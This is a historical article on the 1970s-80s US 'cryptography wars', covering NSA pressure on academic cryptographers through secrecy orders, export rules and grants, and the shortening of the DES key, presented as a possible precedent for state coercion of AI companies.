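# The cryptography wars as a precedent for state coercion of the technology sector

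## Encryption, the NSA and the state's legal powers

The cryptography wars are a dispute, dating from the 1970s and mainly in the United States, over how far a government may control encryption. The US government tried to limit who could study, publish, sell and export strong ciphers, mostly with powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. Between 2023 and 2026, US officials applied similar powers to the companies that train the most capable AI models, which makes the older dispute a possible precedent for the newer one.

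### Keys and key length

Encryption scrambles a readable message using a method, called the cipher, and a secret value, called the key. Someone with the right key can unscramble it, while anyone else has to find a flaw in the cipher, steal the key or guess it. Designers normally assume that the attacker already knows the cipher, so the message's secrecy depends on the key.

On a computer, a key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and the key length is the number of bits. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values. An attacker who tries them one by one (exhaustive search) needs about $2^{n-1}$ attempts on average, half the total. Each added bit doubles the work. A computer testing a billion keys a second needs on average about nine minutes to find a 40-bit key, about fourteen months to find a 56-bit key, and roughly 400 billion times the age of the universe to find a 128-bit key.

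This arithmetic favours the person hiding the message. Doubling the length of a key squares the number of possible keys, since $2^{2n} = (2^n)^2$, but adds only a little work for the user's machine. In *Cryptology Goes Public*, the cryptography historian David Kahn (1979) concluded that codemakers can always stay ahead of codebreakers. That holds only if codemakers are free to choose the key length and codebreakers have to guess the key. A long key does not help if the cipher has a hidden flaw or somebody else keeps a copy of the key. A government that wants to keep reading messages can therefore press for short keys or look for a way around long ones.

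Ordinary ciphers use the same key to lock a message and to unlock it, so two people need a safe way to share that key before they can write to each other. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University developed public-key cryptography, which gives each user a pair of mathematically related keys. The user publishes one, and anyone can encrypt a message with it; only the other key, which stays private, will decrypt the result. Strangers could now correspond in secret without a courier. (The $2^n$ rule describes single-key ciphers. Public-key systems rest on hard mathematical problems and need longer keys for the same strength.)

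### A government monopoly and an agency with two duties

Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside government did serious work on cryptography. A small market for commercial ciphers existed, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), but the government classified the most advanced techniques and kept them largely for soldiers, diplomats and spies. Kahn counted only a few hundred outsiders, hobbyists who solved pencil-and-paper puzzles. Businesses sometimes used codes but almost never tried to break a competitor's.

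Governments guarded cryptography closely because a country that learns its cipher is broken can replace it. For nearly 30 years after the Second World War, the Allies concealed that they had read Germany's main ciphers. In 1937 a US Army patent board decided that two inventions by the cryptologist William Friedman were too important for even a secret patent application.

Computers ended the state's monopoly on cryptography. Thieves no longer had to reach a filing cabinet to steal records, because they could copy data from a computer or a telephone line using a distant terminal. Banks wanted to protect the traffic between cash machines and head office, and scientists in companies and universities began to study how to do so.

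They were entering the field of the National Security Agency (NSA), which President Truman had set up in 1952 by a memorandum that was still secret in 1980. The agency reads foreign communications and protects those of the US government, duties it now calls signals intelligence and cybersecurity. In 2004 it said that both served a single goal, information superiority for America and its allies. This was a fair description when ciphers were government equipment, because American officials used strong ciphers, American codebreakers attacked foreign ones, and each group learned from the other.

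The NSA's duties to intercept foreign communications and to protect American ones conflict once the public uses encryption, because a stronger cipher on the open market can protect both a bank in Chicago and a foreign ministry. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, recorded two NSA concerns about open research. Foreign governments might realise that their systems were weak and adopt better ones, and researchers might accidentally discover and publish principles that the US government used in its own ciphers.

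Weak public encryption was also a security risk. Kahn cited news reports that the Soviet Union was monitoring about 100,000 American telephone calls a year in the Washington area alone, and had profited from listening to American grain dealers' calls when it made a large grain purchase. In February 1979 the White House issued a directive to encourage private firms to protect information that an adversary could use. Kahn also thought the NSA overrated the danger of disclosure. He pointed out that Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the United States had broken it, though he granted that more cautious countries do change their systems on suspicion. The loss of intelligence was therefore a real risk, but outsiders could not measure it well because most of the evidence was secret.

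### The levers

In 1980 the House committee found no law, policy or regulation that gave the NSA authority over private research in cryptography. Existing criminal statutes protected the government's own codes. To reach anyone else's, officials had to borrow, and these are the main powers available to them:

- The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets a defence agency have the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. Such a secrecy order can cover work that a private person did with private money.
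- Arms-export law requires a State Department licence before anyone sends abroad an item on the US Munitions List, or technical data about it. Its civilian counterpart, under the Commerce Department, covers other sensitive goods and technology.
- Deemed exports extend these controls to conversations and laboratories. A person who gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has, in law, exported it.
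- Research grants can carry a clause for prepublication review, under which scientists show their results to an agency before they publish. The agency can then ask for changes or silence.
- Standards fix which technology federal offices use. Firms that exchange data with those offices, or sell to them, have a strong reason to adopt it as well.
- Government purchasing works through the terms of a contract. An agency can demand a particular feature, or shut a supplier out by designating it a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to government systems.
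- Court orders can stop a publication, or make a company hand over data or help investigators. Refusal can bring penalties for contempt.
- The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require firms to accept government contracts and put them first. It also lets the government demand information from industry.

Secrecy orders are the hardest of these powers to contest. Under the U.S. Code section *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Patent Office shows the defence agencies any private application whose disclosure it thinks could harm national security. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but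 an inventor who discloses the invention can lose both the patent and the claim, and risks a fine and up to two years in prison. The House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". It heard of 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the armed services' patent board had requested.

The government still regularly imposes invention secrecy orders. Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, including 356 new ones that year, up from 125 the year before. The NSA sponsored two of the new orders, after sponsoring none in the previous four years. Nearly all orders cover government or contractor work. Private inventors received 76 in the five years to 2024 and none in the final year, so the typical order is very different from those imposed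 on civilian cryptographers in the 1970s.

Export law reaches further because its definitions are broad. Kahn noted that the munitions list put cryptographic devices alongside guns and warships, and that the arms rules counted disclosure to foreigners at a symposium or on a factory visit as export. Read literally, the rules made it illegal for a scientist to give a talk on cryptography without government approval. The civilian export rules could have similar effects. In February 1980 the Commerce Department invoked them to bar foreign scientists from a California conference on new computer technology. It relented when the State Department objected, but set conditions on what technical data speakers could share. The NSA advises on licences for cryptography under both sets of rules, as the National Research Council explained, so it has considerable influence over what leaves the country even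 though it has no licensing power of its own.

The Defense Production Act was not designed with ciphers or software in mind. To use its priority power, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Other parts of the Act offer loans, purchases and subsidies, which firms are free to decline. Presidents have stretched "national defence" to cover everything from vaccines to clean energy, and in October 2026 the Trump administration planned to use the Act to raise petrol and diesel output, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Most of the Act's powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap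 budget measure extends them to 11 December, as the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* reported. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April would limit the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters.

### Prior restraint

Several of these powers apply before publication, where they conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech. A government ban or licence requirement that applies to speech in advance is called a prior restraint, and American courts distrust it more than punishment after the fact. When someone is tried after publishing, the public has already had access to the words and a jury can weigh the harm they did, whereas a censor has to guess at the harm and may silence much lawful speech.

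In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed for prior restraint in exceptional cases, such as the publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Court held that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity, and that the government had failed to overcome it.

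Lily Nestor (2026) argues in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that if the government could not suppress its own classified papers, it should have a harder time using secrecy orders to suppress an idea that a private inventor came up with alone. Nestor accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to meet the test, so the Act as a whole may well survive while particular orders fall. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers had gone further on the arms-export rules, advising the White House that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas.

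Lower courts have sometimes been less protective. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had drawn on public sources. The injunction ended after a newspaper printed similar information. It had been based on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The House committee found nothing to support treating cryptography the same way.

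The larger difficulty is that researchers who receive a secrecy order have a strong constitutional argument but very little chance of getting a judge to rule on it while the order is in force. By 1980 no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Nestor found essentially one later case in which inventors properly raised the free-speech argument, *Damnjanovic v. Air Force*, about a defence for aircraft against heat-seeking missiles. The Air Force lifted its order, then argued that the injury was over, and in 2015 the judge agreed that the inventors could no longer challenge the order on First Amendment grounds. They settled for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. If the inventors had sued sooner, the government could have tried to block the case by claiming that it would expose state secrets.

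### What counts as coercion

Coercion here means a threat or penalty that changes what a firm or researcher does. It excludes persuasion, payment and ordinary regulation. An official who tells a professor why a paper worries the NSA is using persuasion, but if the official adds that publication might lead to prosecution, that is coercion. An agency that buys telephones built to its specification is using payment, and a licence rule that applies equally to every exporter is regulation. A licensing office that delays a company's unrelated applications until the company weakens a product is using coercion.

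A lawful act can still be coercive, as a valid secrecy order is. A threat can also coerce without being carried out. The House committee called export controls a "vague but constant threat" to public cryptography, and attributed the danger to researchers more to the vagueness of the rules than to any record of enforcement.

It is hard to say when the government's use of funding becomes coercive. A new grant with a review clause is an offer, which a scientist can refuse and be no worse off. A warning that existing funding will stop is closer to a penalty, especially for a laboratory that has hired people on the strength of it or a company that has built its business around federal contracts. The effect of pressure is also often hard to prove, because a researcher who shelves a paper seldom records why, and both sides may prefer to call the decision voluntary.

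## The NSA and university cryptographers, 1975 to 1987

A few dozen academic cryptographers, most of whom knew one another, were the first group outside government to encounter these powers. Between 1975 and 1987, officials used patent law and research grants to slow or screen their work, while export law remained a threat to all of it. Very little stayed secret as a result, but the NSA gained access to many of the papers before publication, which it had lacked in 1975.

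### Public-key cryptography and the research grants

In 1975 a scientist with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds basic university research, asked whether only the NSA had legal authority to fund cryptography. Wallerstein (1982) reported in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the NSF's lawyers found no basis for the idea. The NSF continued to make grants in the field, including one to Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford.

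In November 1976 Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie published "New Directions in Cryptography", the first public account of public-key cryptography. Bomgardner notes in *Non-Secret Encryption* that the paper also introduced digital signatures, which let anyone use a public key to check that a message came from the holder of the matching private key. Ralph Merkle, who had reached a similar idea to public-key cryptography independently, also worked with Hellman as a doctoral student.

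The best-known method in the paper lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. They first choose, openly, a large prime number $p$ and a base $g$. One of them picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing $g^a$ by $p$. The other picks a secret $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power, and both arrive at the same key, because

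$$(g^a)^b \equiv (g^b)^a \pmod p.$$

An eavesdropper could see $p$, $g$ and the two transmitted numbers, but nobody knew a practical way to compute the key from them when $p$ was large and well chosen.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised the public-key system now called RSA, after their initials. The user publishes the product of two large secret primes, and the private key is safe as long as nobody can factor that product. *Scientific American* described the system in August 1977. The inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope and received 7,000 requests, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

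This work was unwelcome to the NSA as competition, and also because government cryptologists had discovered the RSA technique five years earlier and still treated it as secret, according to the agency's declassified internal history of the period. NSA staff had reviewed Rivest's application for NSF money, but he had worded it so generally that they sent it back without comment. The Office of Naval Research had also paid for the work. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, later persuaded that office to coordinate future grants of this kind with the agency.

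On 20 April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited the National Science Foundation (NSF) and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over all cryptographic work. NSF staff replied that they had found nearly two years earlier that no such directive covered research. Corry and Boak then said they would have to get a law passed. The two sides agreed that NSA staff would review cryptography proposals only for technical quality, and that the NSF would disregard any advice against funding that came without reasons. Three weeks later Corry wrote as though the foundation had also agreed to weigh the security implications of grants. The House Committee on Government Operations found that it had not, and noted the NSA's tendency to exaggerate its authority in these dealings.

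### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers, received a letter from a member, J. A. Meyer. He wrote that the society's journals had been "exporting" technical articles on encryption, a subject covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's arms-export rules. The IEEE and its authors might therefore face prosecution. Meyer did not name Hellman, but he listed the journal issues containing Hellman's articles and warned that such "modern weapons technologies" could have "more than academic effect". He gave only a home address, but two reporters at the journal *Science*, Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata, found out that he worked for the NSA.

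Shapley saw the letter as intimidation. She believed the agency was passing its official position to academics through someone it could disown. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and concluded in April 1978 that Meyer had acted alone, as an IEEE member, and that no NSA official had prompted him. Inman, who took up his post almost exactly when Meyer wrote the letter, always described it as Meyer's own initiative.

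The NSA's internal history supports the Senate committee's finding that Meyer acted on his own. It was written for readers with high security clearances, so there was little reason to keep up a cover story, and it still describes Meyer as taking matters into his own hands. But according to the same history, the agency had "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public", and using the arms rules against publication was one of the ideas under discussion. Meyer was its main advocate at the agency. He probably had no orders, but he gave the IEEE an accurate idea of what some of his colleagues wanted to do.

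The people who received the warning could not know any of this. Hellman had already tried to avoid trouble by asking NSA staff which research areas to stay out of, but they would not tell him. He now wrote a memo to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz. He granted that secrecy about ciphers had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed encryption too and that weak commercial cryptography itself threatened national security.

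Schwartz replied three days before an IEEE symposium at Cornell University where Hellman's group was due to present. He concluded that neither the rules on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented publication. The arms-export law was less clear because a prosecutor could call a talk an export, although such a case might well fail on First Amendment grounds. Hellman later recalled being told informally that Stanford would defend him in court, but that if he lost, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

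Schwartz also advised that Merkle and another student, Steve Pohlig, not present their own papers. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long trial would hurt a new PhD more than a tenured professor. Both students at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families they let Hellman do it. On 10 October 1977 they stood on the stage while he presented their work.

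The IEEE had decided to go ahead with the meeting, and the government did nothing. The letter failed to stop publication, and the press coverage of it probably brought the papers more readers. But the letter did keep two young researchers from giving their own talks, even though it was only a private person's reading of a vague rule, with no official action behind it. Hellman could take the risk for them because he had tenure and the support of a university's lawyers.

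### The secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai

The government used formal powers the following spring. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee had applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science there. About six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents. According to Wallerstein, officials did not tell him why, for how long, or whether he could appeal.

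Inman admitted in an interview with *Science* that the secrecy order on Davida's work was a "bureaucratic error", because the material had already appeared in the open literature. NSA middle managers had asked for the order, and the agency had no procedure for challenging them. The House Committee on Government Operations rejected this excuse because the Invention Secrecy Act makes the head of the agency responsible. The committee also thought the Patent Office had misread the Act. It argued that when one agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may ask for an order, and the NSF had funded Davida's work.

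The other case concerned a cheap voice scrambler for radio conversations, which Carl Nicolai and fellow inventors in Seattle planned to sell. The decision in this case went to the highest level. *NSA Comes Out of the Closet*, a 1996 article in an internal agency journal, gives the details. The NSA released the article in 2021 but withheld its author's name. Schneier (2021) drew attention to it in *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, and a reader copied out the passage on Nicolai in the comments on Schneier's site.

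In April 1978 two NSA directorates, Research and Engineering and communications security, opposed classifying Nicolai's scrambler. Howard Rosenblum, who ran communications security, pointed out that it used well-known spread-spectrum techniques, which scatter a radio signal across many frequencies to make it hard to intercept. He argued that so many unclassified systems of this kind existed that it was "too late to try to close the door". The Operations directorate considered the scrambler dangerous and still wanted an order. The disagreement closely followed the agency's division between staff who protected American communications and staff who intercepted foreign ones. Inman sided with Operations, telling *Science* that in cases of uncertainty "we should err on the side of national security".

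Both sets of inventors protested, and the press took up their cases. The government rescinded Davida's order in June 1978 and released Nicolai's scrambler in October. By Inman's account, press reports brought the Davida case to his attention, and a higher-level committee then reviewed the order and found it unwarranted. No senior official had reviewed it before. The lack of senior review doesn't explain Nicolai's order as well, because Inman had heard Rosenblum's objections and overruled them. The technology had not changed by October, so the outcry is the most likely reason for that reversal.

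Inman still thought the critics had been unfair. He telephoned the university's chancellor to say that Davida's academic freedom had never been at stake, since a person who applies for a patent means to share an idea only for profit. If Davida had simply sent his work to a journal, Inman said, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". The House committee countered that Goodyear, the tyre company, had applied for patents on a way to destroy toxic chemicals and promised to hand them to the public at no cost. But Inman was right about journals, and this made the power weak against academics. A secrecy order reaches only inventors who seek a patent and have not yet published, and most professors publish first.

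The NSA afterwards required a board of its most senior staff to approve each request for a secrecy order. It also rescinded 62 old orders in one year. By 1980 it had seven in force, six of them on cipher inventions from the 1930s.

### The Justice Department's opinion and Inman's bill

The White House science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the ITAR export rules could apply to privately developed cryptographic ideas. The office answered on 11 May 1978, while the Davida and Nicolai orders were in force, that the rules as written were an unconstitutional prior restraint. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the office reasoned that the licensing scheme had no meaningful safeguards for speakers.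 The office thought a requirement to submit cryptographic papers for review before publication might still be constitutional if it came with procedural protections and precisely drawn guidelines.

Inman disagreed "very much" and told Congress that the opinion did not bind his agency. He said that you hire lawyers to support the positions you have already taken. He preferred the 1978 ruling in *United States v. Edler Industries*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the export controls on technical data about missile parts. But the court upheld them by reading them narrowly, as covering data closely tied to particular weapons. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that a mathematician's ideas were different from blueprints for military equipment, and that its opinion stood.

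Successive administrations left the problem unsolved. In February 1980 the State Department issued a clarification of how ITAR applied to cryptography, but the House committee thought it helped little. In 1981 government lawyers warned that a new draft of the rules could still cover a university lecturer, or an engineer discussing theory at home with foreign friends. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) gave much the same warning about the next draft and advised the State Department to narrow the rules itself instead of waiting for the courts to do it.

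Researchers did not know about the 1978 opinion for almost two years. The White House treated it as confidential advice until a House subcommittee put it on the public record in 1980. A scientist deciding whether to give a talk in 1979 therefore had to weigh the risk of prosecution without knowing that the Justice Department considered the rule unconstitutional.

Over the winter of 1977–78, a group of senior NSA staff gave Inman three choices: do nothing, ask Congress for new controls, or seek voluntary cooperation. One group of analysts favored doing nothing because they feared that any public argument would lead foreign governments, especially in the Third World, to buy better cipher machines. Inman chose to ask Congress, and the agency's lawyer, Daniel Silver, drafted a Cryptologic Information Protection Act. It would have let a new federal board restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic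 material for up to five years, with prison terms of five years for violators.

Congress had passed a law against publishing code secrets in 1933, after a former codebreaker, Herbert Yardley, wrote a second exposé and federal marshals seized the manuscript from his publisher. That law applied to people who had learned the secrets in government service, whereas Silver's bill would have covered people who had worked everything out for themselves, as the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear weapons.

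The bill was "basically dead on arrival", in the words of the NSA's history. Congress and the Carter White House both wanted to loosen the Pentagon's hold on commerce and research. The agency's reputation was also poor after congressional investigations in the mid-1970s. These had revealed, among other things, that for about thirty years the big cable companies had let the NSA and its Army predecessor see their customers' international telegrams.

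The agency could now only seek voluntary cooperation, which meant talking to people it had always avoided. Inman gave the first press interview by any NSA director in 1978 and the first public speech by one in January 1979. In the speech he called the claim that the agency had tried to suppress scholarship "baseless", which is hard to reconcile with the internal history's account of the agency diligently looking for ways to do so. He also said he thought the government had too little power over private cryptography.

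He visited Berkeley, where he and the faculty made no progress for an hour. Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues how they would respond if the admiral was telling the truth and national security really was in danger. They began to discuss possible compromises and how to find an intermediary that both sides could trust. The NSF agreed to fund one, and the American Council on Education, which represents universities, took on the role.

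### The dispute over Adleman's grant

Before the talks had produced anything, the NSA and the NSF gave academics a new reason to be suspicious. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about research proposals from Adleman and Rivest. His staff had reviewed both proposals and concluded that publishing the results would probably do serious harm to national security. He suggested that the two men contact the NSA about funding instead. The year before, he had assured the public that the agency commented only on the technical merits of such proposals.

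The NSF hesitated, then told Adleman that it would fund only the part of his proposal in which the NSA had no interest. A day later Inman phoned him and offered to pay for the rest. Adleman had not applied to the NSA, and he wondered what would happen if the agency later wanted to classify his results and he refused. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies". Adleman was a theorist who studied what makes a computation hard or easy, and Rivest worried that if this counted as cryptography, the NSA could claim an interest in a good deal of basic computer science.

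Adleman was free to refuse the NSA's money, but while the NSF withheld the disputed part of his grant, no other federal money was on offer for that work. The two agencies together had put pressure on him. After *Science* reported the affair, the NSF stopped taking part, and it approved Adleman's proposal on 9 December 1980.

A new condition of the award required Adleman to notify the NSF of any results that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. If they classified the work, he had to help secure his notes. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant, arguing that it conflicted with the institute's policy and was unnecessary because its cryptographers already sent their results to the NSA when they sent them to colleagues for comment. The two sides negotiated milder language, and Rivest received his money in September 1981,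 more than a year after Inman's letter. The NSA had failed to take over either project, but it had helped bring about a review clause in civilian research grants. In 1982 it began awarding its own unclassified grants, and Hellman was among the first to apply.

### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education's Public Cryptography Study Group began meeting in 1980. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. Hellman and Davida both took part. The academics neither had nor requested security clearances, so they could not test the agency's claims about the harm publication might do. They accepted as a working hypothesis that some restraint was necessary. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that they were taking this on faith. It also found that, as late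 as September 1980, nobody had given them the Justice Department's opinion, which the government's side had had for more than two years.

The group first considered requiring authors to submit every paper that met the NSA's definition of cryptography. It rejected the idea, partly because members could not judge how much secrecy was needed and partly because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily if submission was voluntary. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary system for a trial period.

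An author who took part sent a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency was to return it promptly and, if it wanted changes, deletions or a delay, to explain why "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the director of the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to follow the committee's recommendation, and submitting papers to the NSA was voluntary.

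Hellman voted in favour, which surprised people who knew him as a critic of the agency and of the key length in the new federal encryption standard. Inman had lobbied him privately, and Hellman had come to believe that the government had a legitimate interest in what he published. Davida cast the only vote against. In a minority report he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were needed.

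Wallerstein found that authors had put about 46 papers through the process by 1982, a large share of the literature in a field that produced fewer than a hundred papers a year. The NSA raised security concerns about two of them and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. The NSA's history records very few requests for changes, most of them easy to make. Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true, at least while the scheme lasted. These figures cannot show whether some researchers avoided sensitive subjects because they knew the NSA would read their work, and the authors who distrusted the agency most were presumably the least likely to submit papers.

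NSA officials worried about a single "blockbuster" paper, even though the agency's estimate of the danger looks too high if only two papers in 46 caused concern. Such a breakthrough might reach a journal's readers before the agency had understood it, since the security review and the journal's own review ran at the same time. The officials had some reason to worry. The NSA was then designing equipment to stay in use until 2030, while some of its older machines dated from shortly after the Second World War, and one new theoretical result could shorten the life of either. Because authors could ignore the review scheme, it offered no protection against such a paper.

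The scheme also depended on conditions that Wallerstein doubted other sciences could match. Cryptography was a tiny field in which most people knew each other, problem papers were rare, and the reviewing agency used the technology itself and understood it thoroughly. The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman later said it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. By then, according to Stanford Magazine, NSA officials had learned that they would lose a public argument about censorship and had turned to research funding and technical standards, where they could influence the field with less attention.

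### The 1987 order and later reflections

In 1987 the US government briefly imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by three Israeli researchers, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and RSA co-inventor Adi Shamir. They had devised a practical zero-knowledge scheme, which lets people prove that they know a secret without revealing anything about it.

In a simple version, a user holds a secret number $s$ and publishes $v = s^2 \bmod n$, where $n$ is the product of two large primes that nobody else knows. To prove her identity, she picks a random number $r$ and sends $x = r^2 \bmod n$. The checker tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for $r$ or $rs$, then confirms that the square of the answer equals $x$ or $xv$ respectively, modulo $n$. An impostor can prepare an answer to one of these requests but not to both, so the chance of surviving $k$ rounds is $2^{-k}$, or about one in a million after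 twenty. The checker learns nothing about $s$, because either answer on its own looks like a random number.

This time the NSA worked to have the order lifted, and Shamir thanked it. Nine years earlier the agency had requested such orders itself, in Nicolai's case against the advice of its own engineers. It was also odd to apply American secrecy law to the Israelis, who had done their research abroad, merely because they had applied for an American patent.

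Inman and Hellman became friends after the dispute, and each came to think that he had made a mistake. In the 1970s Inman had been puzzled that young academics cared about encryption, because the only private buyers he knew of were drug dealers. He expected foreign governments to adopt the new methods quickly and the NSA to lose much of its intelligence, but the methods spread slowly and the damage was smaller than he had feared. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he told Stanford Magazine. He attributed the limited damage to the slow market, not to the review scheme or the secrecy orders. He said that, looking back, he would have worried less about the NSA's ability to collect intelligence and asked how soon the researchers could have systems ready to protect American companies. He said the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter showed how badly weak encryption and computer security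 outside government can harm the country.

Hellman still thought he had been right about the need for public cryptography, but he was troubled by how he had reached his decision. He recalled that, in the heat of the argument, the thought came to him to forget about what was right, because he would never have more influence on society. Years later he watched a documentary in which scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb tried to explain why they had continued after Germany's defeat. He recognised the same habit of deciding what he wanted to do and then finding reasons for it. Hellman said that he would still have done most of what he did, but that "it could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons", and he vowed never to make a decision that way again.

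## IBM and the Data Encryption Standard

IBM worked more closely with the NSA than the academics did. In the mid-1970s the company let the agency help shape a cipher IBM was about to offer the government, accepted a shorter key, and kept quiet about how it had designed the rest of the cipher. The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and federal offices used for more than twenty years.

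### From cash machines to a federal standard

Horst Feistel, a German-born physicist, worked on military systems for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones before joining IBM in 1968. His manager there, Alan Konheim, writes in *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology* that Feistel devised a new kind of cipher to protect computer files. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM to secure the messages from its cash dispensers, and IBM set up a group under Walter Tuchman to develop Feistel's cipher, Lucifer, for banking.

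Meanwhile the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the Commerce Department office that set computer standards for federal agencies, wanted a cipher for the government's unclassified data. It issued a public call for ciphers in May 1973 and asked the NSA to judge the entries, because almost nobody else had the expertise. The call produced nothing suitable.

The NSA already knew about IBM's ciphers because it had reviewed the company's patent applications for them to decide whether to classify them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Data Encryption Standard* (1987), an appendix to a report for Congress, the agency chose not to, and suggested that IBM submit one of the ciphers, with some modification, for the standard. The agency then gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked on the cipher with him. IBM submitted it after a second call in August 1974. The Commerce Department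 approved the standard in November 1976, and the bureau published it in January 1977.

The bureau could not easily check the advice it received. Some of its computer-security staff had come from the NSA, and the NSA's internal history describes scientists moving back and forth between the two agencies while they worked on the problem.

### Who shortened the key

NSA staff disagreed about whether to help. A good public cipher might spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the agency had recently discovered how much the Soviet Union was learning from American telephone calls, which argued for better protection at home. Once the agency had decided to take part, staff debated how to limit the harm to its codebreaking. A single influential standard might drive out competing ciphers, leaving codebreakers with fewer to deal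 with. According to the NSA's history, the next question was whether the standard could resist everything except a massive search through the keys, yet be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" by expensive means.

The agency therefore helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except exhaustive search, while trying to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, exactly halfway, which looks more like the result of haggling than of a technical calculation.

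Public accounts of the NSA's role were milder. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), based on a classified staff study, found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". It also said that the agency had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made all the pertinent decisions. Tuchman said, "The NSA did not dictate a single wire!", according to an encyclopedia entry in the SolarSPELL digital library. In 1979, Inman said the charge that the NSA had intervened to weaken the standard was "totally false", a statement that Stanford Magazine later judged misleading at best.

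These accounts can be partly reconciled. IBM did agree to 56 bits, so formally the decision was its own. But the Senate summary mentions neither the NSA's request for 48 bits nor its hope of leaving room for an expensive attack, so a reader would conclude that the agency had only given an opinion about what was adequate. In the version of its history that the NSA released in 2007, censors blacked out both points and left only the statement that the two sides had compromised. As a result, outsiders could not check the most important fact in the dispute for about thirty years.

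Accounts from inside the NSA differ. Dickie George, who had served on one of the agency's evaluation teams, spent a year reconstructing the story from old documents. In a talk covered in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), he said that the agency had needed to change the cipher's substitution tables but "didn't see any need to change anything else". He also said that the teams' notes did not all agree and that he had never known about some of the teams. The internal history is better evidence on the key because its account reflects poorly on the agency.

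### The arithmetic of 56 bits

A 56-bit key has $2^{56}$, or about $7.2 \times 10^{16}$, possible values. Bureau officials said their existing machinery would need 17,000 years to try them all, which implies a speed of roughly 134,000 keys a second. Critics replied that an attacker would not use an ordinary computer. Exhaustive search is easy to divide among chips, because each can test its share of the keys independently, so an attacker with enough money can buy as much speed as the job requires.

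In August 1976 the National Bureau of Standards held a workshop on designing a machine to try every DES key. Its report included a forecast that the number of logic gates on a chip would rise from about 3,000 in 1975 to about 250,000 in 1981. Participants disagreed about the machine's cost. Most thought it would take two to ten years to build, at $10 million to $12 million, and then between six months and ten years to run through the keys. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

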